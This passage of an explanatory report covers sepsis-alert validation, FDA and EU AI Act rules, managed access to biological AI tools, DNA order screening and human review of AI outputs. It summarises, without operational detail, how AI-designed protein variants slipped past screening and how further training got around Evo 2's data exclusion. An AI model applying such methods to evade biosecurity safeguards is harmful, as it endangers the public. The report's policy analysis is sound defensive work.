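Other hospitals had similar trouble. In *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model*, Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues (2024) found that the model caught 14.7% of sepsis cases in two county emergency departments. Only 7.6% of its alarms were right, and the median warning time was zero minutes. Researchers at Northwell Health, a hospital system in New York, later pooled 22 studies of Epic's prediction tools and found that the sepsis model's average AUROC was 0.65 (TechTarget). They concluded in *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* that the tools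 were generally less accurate, and more variable, than Epic's own figures suggested.

### What Epic changed

Epic released a second version in 2022, which combines many small decision trees instead of multiplying each input by a fixed weight as the first did. Epic trained it on the Sepsis-3 clinical definition of sepsis, which requires a suspected infection and signs of organ failure. Hospitals can retrain it on their own patients. By August 2025, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using the second version, and more than 100 organisations were still using the original.

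Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested the new version on 227,091 visits to four health systems, each of which had first tuned it to local data. To make the comparison fair, they set the threshold at each health system to catch 60% of sepsis cases.

| Health system | Sepsis rate | Threshold score | AUROC | Specificity | Alarms that were right |
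|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 4.1% | 14 | 0.82 | 83% | 13% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 6.4% | 29 | 0.85 | 88% | 26% |
| Emory Healthcare | 3.5% | 37 | 0.90 | 94% | 25% |
| MetroHealth | 1.8% | 35 | 0.92 | 96% | 20% |

The new version did better than the original at all four systems, where the original had an AUROC of 0.65 to 0.84 and 7% to 14% of its alarms were right. This time Epic's own figure, an AUROC of 0.83 to 0.86, was about right. But a Michigan hospital using Emory's threshold of 37 would have missed many more patients. Michigan's alarms were also less reliable than MetroHealth's, even though sepsis was more than twice as common in Michigan. Wong and colleagues suggest that the model works better on infections patients already have when they arrive than on those that develop during a complicated hospital stay.

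The 60% sensitivity figure also leaves out some patients. Epic advises against using scores from a patient's first hour if there is no blood count yet, so the study excluded anyone who met the criteria for sepsis in that hour without a blood count. These patients made up 30% of all cases at Michigan. Counting them as misses would lower sensitivity there to about 42%.

Testing a tool in live use can also make it look better than it is. An alert may prompt a doctor to order cultures and antibiotics, and those orders are part of the definition of sepsis that testers use to judge the alert. Dutta and colleagues avoided this by storing the new version's scores for 198,494 visits without showing them to clinicians. At a threshold that balanced misses against false alarms, it caught 82.4% of cases, and 11.4% of its alarms were correct. It flagged 21% of all visits, roughly the share the first version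 flagged in Michigan, but caught a far larger share of the cases.

They also scored the model against three official definitions of sepsis. Depending on the definition, 1.2% to 2.9% of the same visits involved sepsis, the AUROC ranged from 0.85 to 0.94, and 5.9% to 11.4% of alarms were correct. So someone has to define a positive case, even for a narrow yes-or-no task.

Testers must also decide what counts as a prediction. The model recalculates each patient's score every 15 minutes, but most studies count only each patient's highest score. Using a version without local retraining, Tuttle and colleagues found that 14.5% of alarms were right by this measure. When they checked hour by hour whether sepsis followed within eight hours, only 4% were right. Many hospitals mute an alert for some hours after it goes off, which Wong and colleagues recommend to reduce the burden on staff. But in Tuttle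 and colleagues' simulation, muting cut the AUROC from 0.62 to 0.53, probably because early false alarms silenced later correct ones.

None of these three studies of the new version measured whether more patients survived. Dutta and colleagues know of only one study that links either version to fewer deaths, a comparison of one hospital system before and after it introduced the alert. They think that study may be badly biased, because staff who look harder for sepsis also find milder cases.

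### Clearance by the FDA

In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, and software is generally a device if its maker intends it for diagnosing, treating or preventing disease. Most AI devices reach the market through the 510(k) route. The company identifies a similar device already legally on sale, called the predicate, and tries to show that its own product is "substantially equivalent" (Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices*). The two must have the same intended use. If the technology differs, the company must show that the new product is as safe and effective as the predicate and raises no different questions of safety. For diagnostic software, the evidence is typically a test on labelled cases. The FDA then either clears the product or finds it not equivalent.

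A company whose moderate-risk product has no predicate can file a De Novo request, and its product can then serve as a predicate for others. The riskiest devices need premarket approval, for which the company must show directly that the device is safe and effective. The FDA's list of AI devices, which the agency cautions is incomplete, had 1,614 entries on 5 September 2026. IntuitionLabs counted 1,553 that came through the 510(k) route, 40 through De Novo requests and 21 through premarket approval. The total was 1,451 a year earlier, and none of the devices uses generative AI, according to The Medical Futurist's *The Current State Of Over 1600 FDA-Approved, AI-Based Medical Devices*.

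Showing equivalence means comparing a product with an older one. It doesn't establish that patients do better with either, or how many false alarms a particular hospital should expect. FDA's draft guidance, *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions*, includes an example of a model card, a short summary of what a model is for and how it performed. A hospital could use one to compare the test patients with its own, but the recommendation to provide one isn't binding.

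Some medical software needs no clearance at all. Congress exempted certain decision-support programs in 2016, and FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), in the version of 29 January, explains how the agency applies the exemption. A program has to meet all four conditions:

1. It doesn't analyse medical images, or signals and patterns from sensors and diagnostic instruments.
2. It works with medical information such as test results, patient records and clinical guidelines.
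3. It supports or gives recommendations to a health professional, without replacing or directing that person's judgement.
4. The professional can independently review the basis for each recommendation, and so doesn't have to rely mainly on the software.

The third condition normally requires a program to offer more than one option. But the FDA now says it won't enforce the device rules against a program that offers a single recommendation if only one option is clinically appropriate and the program meets the other conditions. For example, a program may suggest one particular antibiotic based on a patient's symptoms and recent hospital stays. National Law Review's *Ringing in the New Year with Digital Health* (2026) pointed out that an earlier version of the guidance, published that same month, gave no test for when only one option is appropriate. The later version adds examples but still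 no general test, so developers can largely decide for themselves.

A sepsis alert probably fails the fourth condition. The FDA thinks that professionals facing an urgent decision are unlikely to have time to review the software's reasoning and are more likely to defer to it. The agency would not regulate a program that estimates a patient's long-term risk of heart trouble from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test, but would regulate the same program if it predicted trouble within 24 hours. CITI Program, a training provider, lists sepsis and stroke alerts among the software that remains regulated.

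For exempt programs, the professional's judgement replaces the regulator's check. This is reasonable when the software matches a prescription against a published list of drug interactions, because a doctor can look up the entry. It is less reasonable for a statistical model with dozens of inputs. The FDA recommends that developers describe the data and validation results in plain language, but a doctor who reads that description still can't rework the calculation for an individual patient.

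### The EU's high-risk duties

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, covers many more kinds of tool than medical devices. A system is high-risk if it is a product that already needs an outside safety assessment under EU law, such as a medical device, or a safety component of one. It is also high-risk if its intended purpose is on a list that includes remote biometric identification, hiring, credit scoring and emergency patient triage. A listed tool is exempt if it poses no significant risk, for example because it only performs a "narrow procedural task" such as sorting documents. The developer decides whether the exemption applies and must document the reasons, but a listed tool that profiles individuals is always high-risk.

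Before selling a high-risk system, the developer must identify foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, reduce them, and test the system against measures chosen in advance. The training and test data must be relevant and sufficiently representative of the people and places the system is meant for. The developer must also write technical documentation, build in automatic logging, design the system so that people can oversee it, and protect it against errors and attacks. The instructions must tell deployers how accurate the system is and when it may perform worse. The Act requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy but sets no minimum sensitivity or positive predictive value, so what counts as appropriate depends on technical standards and the developer's judgement.

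A conformity assessment then checks whether the developer has met these duties. An independent body checks medical software as part of the assessment it already needs as a device. Developers of most systems on the list of purposes check their own work, but biometric systems need an outside assessor unless the developer has fully applied recognised standards. Finally, the developer signs a declaration of conformity, attaches the CE mark and, for most listed purposes, registers the system in an EU database. The EU has postponed these duties, so it is too early to know how well they work.

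The two systems differ more on police face recognition than on the other three tools. The Act classifies it as high-risk and requires its developer to document its accuracy. No US federal agency has to approve it before a police force buys it.

### Where approval falls short

Both routes assess a tool for its developer's written intended use, but users may apply it to something else. US law generally leaves doctors free to use a cleared device for other purposes. Under the AI Act, anyone who repurposes a system in a way that makes it high-risk takes on the developer's duties. But somebody has to notice the change in use first, and it can be small. In Dutta and colleagues' study, the sepsis model's AUROC for predictions over the next eight hours was 0.90 in emergency departments, 0.82 on ordinary wards and 0.76 in intensive care. A police force makes a similar mistake if it buys software tested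 on clear, front-facing photographs and then searches with a blurred still, probably with less information about how much accuracy it loses.

Local differences cause trouble even when everyone follows the instructions. Wong and colleagues say that hospitals should test the model on their own patients, but that many use such tools without doing so. A proper test takes a lot of work. Staff at Mass General Brigham matched the model's inputs to their own records, retrained it on about 250,000 past visits and ran it silently for more than five months. In that time, its two critical access hospitals together had only 102 cases of sepsis, about 50 each. If an alert caught 80% of 50 cases, its true sensitivity could plausibly be from 69% to 91%. A small rural hospital might need years to learn whether its alert works, so it will have to rely on evidence from hospitals that may not resemble it.

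Some tools fall outside both regimes. The AI Act excludes systems developed and used solely for scientific research, and the FDA doesn't regulate software for designing proteins in a laboratory, although a medicine developed with it will need approval. This is sensible for AlphaFold, because biologists test its predictions anyway. Protein-design software is a harder case, because the usual measures of accuracy don't show whether it is safe to release, and a more reliable program may also be better at designing toxins.

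## Limiting who can use a dangerous tool

When a tool is dangerous mainly because of what its users might do, control depends mostly on who can run it and whether they can turn its output into something physical. Biological AI tools are the clearest example. Some design proteins, some predict how a mutation will change a virus, and some generate long stretches of DNA. In *How the UK Government should address the misuse risk*, Smith, Rose and colleagues at the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, call these tools "narrow but highly capable".

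### Why a sequence model can't refuse

A chatbot can decline a request for help with a weapon because developers have trained it to do so and because the request is in ordinary language, which often reveals the user's purpose. A protein-design model receives only a partial sequence or a target shape, which could be identical for a vaccine researcher and a poisoner. *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools*, a report by Carter and Butchello (2026) for the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), gives the example of tools that predict how deadly an emerging virus is or how readily it spreads. These predictions could guide vaccine development or help someone design a more harmful variant.

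*Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares, 2026) describes a similar case from chemistry. Developers had built a drug-discovery program to avoid toxic molecules. When researchers repurposed it to look for them instead, it listed tens of thousands of candidates within hours. The program represented toxicity as a number, and it worked the same way regardless of why a user wanted that number to be high or low.

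A developer can add a filter that rejects particular inputs, such as sequences from dangerous viruses. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) lists training models to refuse queries about such viruses as a possible safeguard. But this kind of refusal depends on the virus rather than the user's purpose, so it also blocks vaccine researchers.

Chatbots don't reliably refuse dangerous requests. SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* found that the least cautious model refused under 10% of dangerous biological queries, while the most cautious refused almost all of them. The best open-weight model refused less than half. Developers can still measure and improve a chatbot's refusal rate, but Chan and colleagues conclude that safety methods for general-purpose models transfer poorly to biological models.

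### How many tools are dangerous

The Centre for Long-Term Resilience and RAND Europe published a Global Risk Index for biological AI tools in September 2025. Zakaria (2026) describes the method in a presentation, *Global Risk Index AI-Enabled Biological Tools*. The team searched the literature and consulted experts to find 1,131 tools in eight categories, such as protein engineering and predicting a pathogen's properties. It judged that 367 might have frontier capabilities, and chose 57 of these for detailed scoring to cover a variety of tasks and designs.

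RAND's *Risk Index Observatory (RIO) for AI Biological Tools* scored 57 tools on their capabilities relevant to misuse, such as whether they could help someone make a known toxin more harmful. It also scored how mature and available each tool was, and combined the two results. Thirteen tools, or 23%, fell in the highest band, "Red", for which the index recommends action. Another 15 were "Amber", meaning that someone should follow them up case by case, and the other 29 needed no immediate action.

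According to Bengio, Clare and colleagues, eight of the 13 high-risk ("Red") tools, or 61.5%, were fully open source. With so few tools, reclassifying one of the eight as not fully open source would lower the figure by almost eight percentage points. The scoring method also inflates the figure somewhat. Availability counts towards a tool's score, so a program that anyone can download is more likely to be rated Red than an equally capable program behind a login. The team didn't choose the 57 tools it scored at random, so the index doesn't imply that 23% of all 1,131 tools are dangerous.

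Chan and colleagues report a more informative result from the index, which showed no correlation between a tool's misuse-relevant capabilities and its accessibility. If developers were holding back their most dangerous tools, those tools should have been harder to obtain.

Outsiders can't easily check any of this because, as Manlangit, Sorensen and colleagues note in *AI-enabled Biological Tool Policy Dashboard*, the index doesn't name the tools it scored. The secrecy is understandable, since a public list of the most dangerous downloadable programs would help people who want to misuse them. The scores are best treated as a guide to which tools to test first, and Zakaria recommends urgent, deeper testing of the priority tools. *We need more empirical research on biological AI model safety*, a forum post, notes that little published work directly measures what these models can do.

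RAND is building a successor, the Risk Index Observatory, which will score new tools as they appear and eventually find many of them automatically. It will publish summaries and share the details only with trusted governments. A planned calculator will let developers estimate the risk of their own tools. As of late August 2026, the observatory was still under development, and its project page gave only the scores of the original 57 tools.

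Surveys of safeguards measure how many developers report any protection at all, whether or not their tool is dangerous. Bengio, Clare and colleagues cite a study that found safeguards in only 3% of 375 biological AI tools. In *Announcing expanded biology AI coverage*, Villalobos and Atanasov of Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI models, report that fewer than 3% of the roughly 360 models in their dataset had safeguards. The most capable models tended to have more safeguards.

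A newer and larger survey, Epoch AI's *Expanding our analysis of biological AI models*, covers 1,196 models and found documented safeguards in 3.2% of them. The survey includes leading general-purpose language models, 95% of which have safeguards. Without those, the share falls to 1.4%, or fewer than 20 models.

These percentages are less worrying than they sound, because many biological tools, such as programs that predict whether two proteins will interact, probably don't need a safeguard. The number of the 13 Red tools that have one would be more useful, but the surveys weren't designed to measure that.

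### Leaving hazardous data out of training

Developers can first limit misuse when they choose training data. NTI's *Developing Guardrails for AI Biodesign Tools* (2024) suggested that excluding data on viruses and toxins might prevent a model from generating dangerous designs. Evo 2 is a model that reads and generates DNA. The Arc Institute, a research organisation, trained it on about nine trillion base pairs of DNA from all domains of life but left out the genomes of viruses known to infect humans. The open version of ESM3, a protein model, has similar gaps in its training data.

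Leaving data out has an advantage over adding a filter because users have no separate component to switch off. But anyone who has a model's weights can train it further. Chan and colleagues describe a study in which further training got around Evo 2's data exclusion, though the resulting ability was modest. Exclusion therefore works best if the model stays on the developer's servers or if the missing data are hard to get.

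Some of the most worrying data are hard to get. Carter and Butchello call data a key bottleneck for tools that work with pathogens, and say that a model trained on new laboratory results may have abilities that no other model has. Whoever holds those results can control the model by controlling the dataset. Some databases already have modest controls. GISAID, which holds influenza and coronavirus sequences, requires users to register with an institutional email address and accept its terms. An August 2026 RAND report recommends protecting biological datasets as well as the tools, according to Axios' *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (2026).

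Excluding data on human viruses from a model's training will probably also make the model less useful to people who develop vaccines against those viruses.

### Managed access

Managed access means giving a tool only to users whose identity and purpose someone has checked. Carter and Butchello propose four risk levels and two ways of providing a tool. The developer can hand over the full model, with its code, data and weights, or keep the model on a server and let people send it queries through an application programming interface (API).

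| Risk level | Example | Who may have the full model | Who may use it through an API |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, very low | Predicts whether a protein will interact with other molecules | Anyone | Anyone |
| 2, low | A broad model of proteins or genomes that nobody has validated in experiments | Identifiable, legitimate users | Anyone |
| 3, medium | Designs variants of a common gene-therapy virus that can evade existing immunity | The same, with a reason to use the tool | Identifiable, legitimate users |
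| 4, high | Trained on the genomes of high-risk pathogens and validated with new experiments | The same, with a specific project that needs the tool | The same, with a reason to use the tool |

From level 2 upwards, using a tool through an API requires only the checks that apply to a full copy of a tool one level lower. The checks can be lighter because the safeguards stay in place and the developer's staff can see what users do. A tool can move up a level if it was trained on new experimental data, can design molecules very unlike natural ones, or can work across many organisms.

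In the lightest check, the developer confirms an email address or phone number and an affiliation with a relevant institution or group. To establish that someone has a reason to use the tool, the developer might hold a video call or look at a government ID, and then check for publications, conference appearances or an employer in the field. For a specific project, the developer would also look at grant documents or institutional approval, or contact a colleague who knows about the work.

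Both these checks and monitoring can supply some of the evidence of a user's intent that a sequence lacks. Several of Carter and Butchello's interviewees said that even counting a user's queries could reveal unusual behaviour. If someone used a general-purpose protein tool to request designs related to a high-risk pathogen, the system could flag the request, and staff could ask questions or withhold the output.

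Companies already restrict access to some AI tools, partly for commercial reasons. Anyone can use a version of AlphaFold 3 on Google DeepMind's servers, but only users with an academic or other noncommercial affiliation can download its weights. *Know Your Scientist* (2026) proposes a three-tier system in which research institutions vouch for users and software monitors outputs and users' behaviour.

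The checks tend to favour scientists at rich, established universities. A researcher at a new institute in a poorer country may have a good reason to use the tool but few publications and no well-known employer. Carter and Butchello's interviewees wanted flexible criteria for this reason, and one preferred a human judge to automated checks. But somebody has to keep checking applicants for years, which is difficult for a university laboratory with little money and high staff turnover. Carter and Butchello want funders to pay for shared platforms that would check applicants for many tools at once.

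Identity checks also don't stop an insider with real credentials, as Chan and colleagues point out. The framework is still a proposal, which Carter and Butchello developed from interviews and a workshop, so it doesn't include evidence of how many malicious users the checks would catch.

### Withholding the weights

Managed access stops working once a developer publishes the weights. Weights are a file of numbers, and anyone with a copy and a suitable computer can run the model offline, alter it or pass it on. The developer can delete the original download, but not the copies on other people's machines. A licence can forbid misuse, but enforcing it means finding out who broke it. A developer can switch from an API to open weights later but can't reverse that switch.

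Developers also adapt published models into new ones. Epoch AI found that 253 of the 1,196 models in its newer survey were made by further training an existing model. Of those, 58 were based on ESM-2, a family of protein models. Removing ESM-2 from the internet would not stop people from using those 58 models.

A tool's risk level can rise after its release, and by then it is too late to restrict an open model. The table's example of a level 2 tool is a broad model that nobody has validated in experiments. Someone may run those experiments later, and successful results are one of Carter and Butchello's reasons for considering a higher level. Chan and colleagues describe how researchers used Evo and Evo 2 to generate complete genomes for bacteriophages, which are viruses that infect bacteria. Sixteen of the phages worked in the laboratory. They don't infect people, and no published study has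 yet taken a new human pathogen from AI design to experimental confirmation.

It isn't clear how many biological models are open in this sense. Bengio, Clare and colleagues say that most biological AI tools have open weights, but Epoch AI found that only about 23% of the models in its survey did. The two sources may have used different samples or definitions. In Epoch AI's survey, about 58% of models came with public code for running them and 46% with public training data.

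Withholding the weights achieves little if the training code and data are public, because a competent team with enough computing power can train an equivalent model. The computing power is often affordable. Most models in Epoch AI's survey have between tens of millions and a few billion parameters, which is small by current standards. This is one reason why rules written for chatbots don't suit biological tools. *Towards Responsible Governance of Biological Design Tools* (2023) made this point, because these tools need less computing power to train and their developers often release them openly. GovAI's *Managing Risks from AI-Enabled Biological Tools* adds that voluntary restraint is less likely to work for biological tools because many research groups in many countries build them, whereas only a handful of companies build the leading chatbots.

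If one group withholds its model, another may publish something similar. For general-purpose language models, SecureBio puts the gap between the best closed and open models at only about four months. A delay of a few months can help if someone uses it to prepare a defence, but it doesn't restrict access permanently.

### Screening DNA orders

A sequence in a computer file can't infect or poison anyone until someone makes the protein or virus, which normally requires DNA that encodes it. Many laboratories order their DNA from specialised firms, which use software to compare each order with known hazardous sequences. For a risky order, the firms often ask for documents from the customer's institution and a signature from its biosafety officer, a stricter check than any in Carter and Butchello's framework. Screening also covers designs from any source, including models whose weights are already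 public.

Screening software has relied heavily on similarity to known hazards, so it may miss an AI-designed protein sequence that looks different but does the same thing. In *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools* (*Science*, 2025), Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues tested how serious this gap was. According to the news site heise online, they used an open-source AI tool to create more than 75,000 variants of known dangerous proteins and ran them through four commercial screening systems.

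Thousands of the variants went undetected before the researchers worked with the screening providers to update their software. In a second trial, the updated systems caught 97% of the most dangerous sequences, according to GlobalSpec, a trade publication. The two results aren't directly comparable, because the first is a count across all the variants and the second is a rate for the most dangerous ones. They show that the update closed much of a real gap, but not how much the detection rate rose.

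The remaining 3% is also hard to interpret. The variants were computer predictions, and Wittmann and colleagues didn't establish how the proteins would behave in reality, so some of the missed sequences might be harmless. But a firm that receives many orders can't treat a 3% miss rate as negligible if even a few of the missed designs would work.

Some of the data from Wittmann and colleagues' study of screening could have helped people bypass it. Microsoft, where the project began, worked with the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science to arrange tiered access to the riskier material.

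The study used variants of proteins already known to be dangerous. An expert quoted by the Science Media Centre said that predicting which entirely new proteins might be dangerous remains a significant challenge. Screening also has to keep up with the spread of benchtop machines that make DNA outside the specialised firms. Screening protects less if some firms don't do it, and *AIxBio Horizon Scan* (Teran, 2026), a review for NTI, reports the first serious bipartisan US bill to make it compulsory.

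### The dispute over open weights

Much of the case for open weights is the same as for sharing any scientific work. Other researchers need a model's code, data and weights to reproduce its results, review them properly and improve on them. About a fifth of the models in Epoch AI's survey were built from someone else's model. Openness also helps defence. Wittmann and colleagues used an open-source tool to find the gaps in DNA screening, and Bengio, Clare and colleagues think that using AI to detect pathogens and develop vaccines and drugs is probably a key protection, given how limited present safeguards are. Open weights also reach scientists whom an access committee might wrongly reject. Overcautious safeguards on general-purpose models already draw complaints, according to interviews for NTI's *AIxBio Horizon Scan*.

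An API can meet some of these needs better than a download. Running a model takes hardware and technical skill that many laboratories lack, so Carter and Butchello distinguish between a model that is open and one that people can use. Some APIs let users adapt a model to their own data without seeing its weights. But a reviewer who can only send queries can't inspect the model, and a hosted service may change or close. Carter and Butchello therefore treat review, reproduction and further development as legitimate reasons for giving verified users the full model.

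A harder disagreement is about how much these tools would help someone who wants to cause harm. Making a pathogen takes practical laboratory skill, which a better design doesn't supply. Chan and colleagues describe a randomised study of 153 people in which language models from mid-2025 didn't significantly improve novices' ability to complete laboratory tasks. In a 2026 study of tasks done entirely on a computer, novices with language models were about four times as accurate as those with only the internet. Both studies tested general-purpose models, so they provide little direct evidence about design tools, but they suggest that the physical work is the bigger obstacle. A 2025 report from the US National Academies, summarised in *The Age of AI in the Life Sciences* (2025), also found that current biological models can't predict very well how a pathogen causes disease.

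People who favour restriction can accept all of this. Weights published today will still be available when laboratory robots are cheaper and better. Language-model agents that operate biological tools, the subject of Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026), may also reduce the skill a user needs. A trained group with its own laboratory doesn't face the novice's main obstacle. Defenders may need longer to develop and distribute a vaccine than an attacker needs to use a design, so the same tool may not help both sides equally.

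A single rule for every tool seems hard to justify. The index found no need for immediate action on half of its 57 leading tools, and restricting those would slow research for little benefit. For a level 4 tool, the checks are worth having even if they rarely stop anyone, because an outbreak would be so much worse than the inconvenience of a video call. A developer can also reverse a mistaken restriction, unlike a mistaken release.

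Limiting access is difficult in practice because someone has to identify the dangerous tools before they are released. University groups build most of these tools, often without any biosecurity expertise, and academic careers reward publication. It is too late to limit access to the eight Red tools that were already fully open, and DNA screening is now the main control left for them.

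## Human review of a tool's outputs

Once a tool is approved and available only to the right people, a person is usually the last control before its output affects anyone. A nurse decides whether a sepsis alarm is real, and a detective decides whether to visit the top match from a facial recognition search. Much of the case for preferring tools to agents depends on how well these people judge the outputs.

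### Approving, watching and reviewing

Human oversight is closest when someone has to approve each output before it takes effect, as when a radiologist signs every report that a program drafts. This suits decisions that are few and serious. If a program produces thousands of outputs an hour, people can only review exceptions. In the fraud-detection system described earlier, for example, reviewers see only payments that reach a threshold score, so they never see a fraudulent payment that scores just below it.

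Someone can also review a tool's overall performance across many cases. A doctor who sees one patient at a time can't tell that a tool misses more cases among older women, but a colleague with the totals can, using statistical monitoring. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) call this kind of review systemic oversight and distinguish it from real-time oversight of single outputs. They add a compliance layer, in which, for example, a hospital's compliance officer orders that a model be retrained based on patient reports. They argue that effective oversight often needs all three.

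Reviewing a tool's outputs also doesn't catch what the tool misses. In the earlier example of 10,000 patients, the sepsis alert raised 1,140 alarms and missed 40 ill patients. A nurse who judged every alarm correctly would dismiss the 980 false ones, but the 40 missed patients would still go untreated unless someone noticed them by other means. Relying on the alert can make staff less likely to notice them. Bengio and colleagues' *International AI Safety Report* notes that users of older automated systems, in aviation for example, acted on bad advice from the system and also overlooked problems it hadn't flagged.

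### What Article 14 asks

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. According to the summary in the European Commission's *Article 14*, overseers must be able to monitor, interpret and override the system, and must be aware that they may rely on it too much. Psychologists call this automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output and discount evidence against it. Developers build in some safeguards and deployers add others, in proportion to the risk. Deployers must also assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support, according to Springlex's *Article 26 Obligations of deployers of high-risk AI systems* (2024).

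The Act is stricter about identifying people remotely by their faces or other biometric features. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified it. The reason given in the Act's preamble, quoted by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, is that an incorrect match can have significant consequences for the person concerned. The preamble also allows one of the two people to be the system's operator. The rule does not apply to law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where two checks would be disproportionate under EU or national law (*Article 14*). A country can therefore excuse its police from the second check, even though a wrong match by the police can lead to someone being detained.

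The high-risk duties do not apply yet. The law that postponed them entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). SAIG's guide to Article 14 gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for the sensitive purposes listed in the Act, such as hiring, and 2 August 2028 for regulated products, such as medical devices.

The Act doesn't give a number for "effectively". Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025), in *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, describe an earlier analysis by Sterz and colleagues, which holds that an overseer is effective only if four conditions are met:

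1. Causal power: the overseer can intervene. A nurse who must follow a treatment protocol whenever the alarm sounds doesn't have this power.
2. Epistemic access: the overseer knows enough to recognise a bad output and what to do about it.
3. Self-control: the overseer is in a fit state to do the job, and isn't exhausted, for example.
4. Fitting intentions: the overseer wants to do the job properly.

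A law can fairly directly require that reviewers have an override button and training, but their attention and motives depend on how an employer organises the work. Faas and colleagues asked small groups of psychologists and computer scientists to check an AI system's marks for 82 student answers in 20 minutes, which is less than 15 seconds per answer. Many of them tried to check every answer anyway, and found this ineffective and frustrating. The study was a design workshop, not a test of accuracy, but plenty of real reviewers have a similar amount of time.

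### When review reduces errors

Suppose that each output is either right or wrong, and that the reviewer can only accept or reverse it. The tool errs at rate e. The reviewer catches a share c of the errors, and wrongly overturns a share f of the correct outputs. The final error rate is then

e(1 − c) + (1 − e)f

The first term is the errors that the reviewer missed. The second is the errors that the reviewer introduced.

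If a tool errs 2% of the time, 1,000 outputs contain 20 errors. A reviewer who catches 40% of errors (c = 40%) and overturns 3% of correct outputs (f = 3%) will catch 8 of these and miss 12, but will also turn about 29 of the 980 correct outputs into errors. The total after review is about 41 errors, about twice as many as without it.

Review reduces errors only if the final rate is below e, which simplifies to

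c / f > (1 − e) / e

For a tool that errs 2% of the time, the right-hand side is 49, so the reviewer has to be more than 49 times as likely to overturn a wrong output as a correct one. If c stays at 40%, f has to be below about 0.8%. Solving the condition for e gives e > f / (c + f), so this particular reviewer is useful only if the tool errs more than about 7% of the time.

| Tool's errors per 1,000 outputs | Errors missed | Errors introduced | Total after review |
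|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 6 | 30 | 36 |
| 20 | 12 | 29 | 41 |
| 50 | 30 | 29 | 59 |
| 70 | 42 | 28 | 70 |
| 100 | 60 | 27 | 87 |
| 200 | 120 | 24 | 144 |

When errors are rare, most of a reviewer's objections are to correct outputs, just as most sepsis alarms are false. Improving a tool can therefore turn a helpful reviewer into a harmful one, even if the reviewer's behavior doesn't change.

Errors sometimes need to be weighted by the harm they do. If an error by the tool does ten times as much harm as one the reviewer introduces, the 20 original errors count as 200. After review the total is 12 × 10 + 29, or 149, so the same reviewer is worth having. This is often the case in medicine, where an unnecessary blood test does much less harm than a missed infection. However, the formula holds only if reversing a wrong output makes it right. Many outputs have more than two possible values, so a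 reviewer can replace one mistake with another.

The formula also treats c as fixed, when it probably falls as errors become rarer. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare items often missed in visual searches*, had people look for target objects in cluttered images. They missed 7% of the targets when half the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. A reviewer looking for one bad output in fifty has much the same task, though the study did not involve AI. Kaya and Bogers (2026), in *Human, Algorithm, or Both*, cite an experiment on what its author called "falling asleep at the wheel", in which experienced recruiters did better with a lower-quality AI system than with a good one.

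### What reviewers do in experiments

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, pooled 106 experiments that compared people alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, the combination did better than people alone but worse than the better of the two alone. The losses were concentrated in tasks where people had to make a decision. Combining the two tended to help when people were better than the AI and to hurt when the AI was better, which is roughly what the formula would predict. The experiments date from 2020 to 2023, so they are limited evidence about recent systems, though the formula still applies.

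Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) looked more closely at the reviewers in *Bias in the Loop*. They had 2,784 online workers check greenhouse gas emissions figures against tables in company reports. Each worker saw ten tables, each with a figure presented as an AI system's output. The researchers had written the figures themselves, so they knew which ones were wrong. They scored the workers on the last seven tables, four of which had a wrong figure.

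The workers caught 82% of spelling errors, such as two swapped digits, and about 77% of figures taken from the wrong year or category. They caught only 31% of errors that required understanding the rules for what counts as an emission. In one table, 79% of the workers rejected a correct figure that took specialist knowledge to verify. So both c and f depend heavily on whether the reviewer understands the subject.

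The experiment also varied how much work it took to object. Half the workers only had to mark a figure as wrong, and the other half had to supply the right one. The second group objected less often. Bengio and colleagues correctly report that workers tended to let errors through when correcting them took effort, but they leave out that the second group also rejected fewer correct figures and was no less accurate overall (68% against 66% for the first group, a difference that disappeared once Beck and colleagues controlled for other factors).

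Making objections harder could even improve results when a tool is accurate. Suppose, using invented figures, that asking reviewers for reasons lowers c from 40% to 30% and f from 3% to 1%. With the 2% tool, about 24 errors per 1,000 outputs would then remain after review, compared with 41. A hospital that worries mainly about missed infections might still want objections to be as easy as possible.

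Workers who were sceptical of AI caught more errors and were more accurate overall, but they also rejected more correct figures. Most of the scored figures were wrong, which favoured anyone inclined to object, so the result doesn't show that sceptics are better reviewers in general. With a tool that is right 98% of the time, the sceptics might do worse than the enthusiasts.

A bonus of £0.75 for the most accurate 10% of workers didn't improve accuracy, though it may have been too small or too hard to win. Whether the first three figures were all right or all wrong made no difference either. Every worker saw the AI's suggestions, so the experiment can't show how many of the mistakes people would have made without them. It measures how well people review, which is only part of automation bias.

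Online workers also have little at stake. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found nine studies with evidence of automation bias and four without. The four without it all tested experts on tasks from their own field, while five of the nine with it used crowdworkers on tasks they had no stake in or knowledge of. The survey suggests that much of the reported bias may come from participants with no incentive to check properly. That is encouraging for hospitals, but the comparison rests on only thirteen studies, which used different tasks and tools.

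### Recruiters and a recommended list

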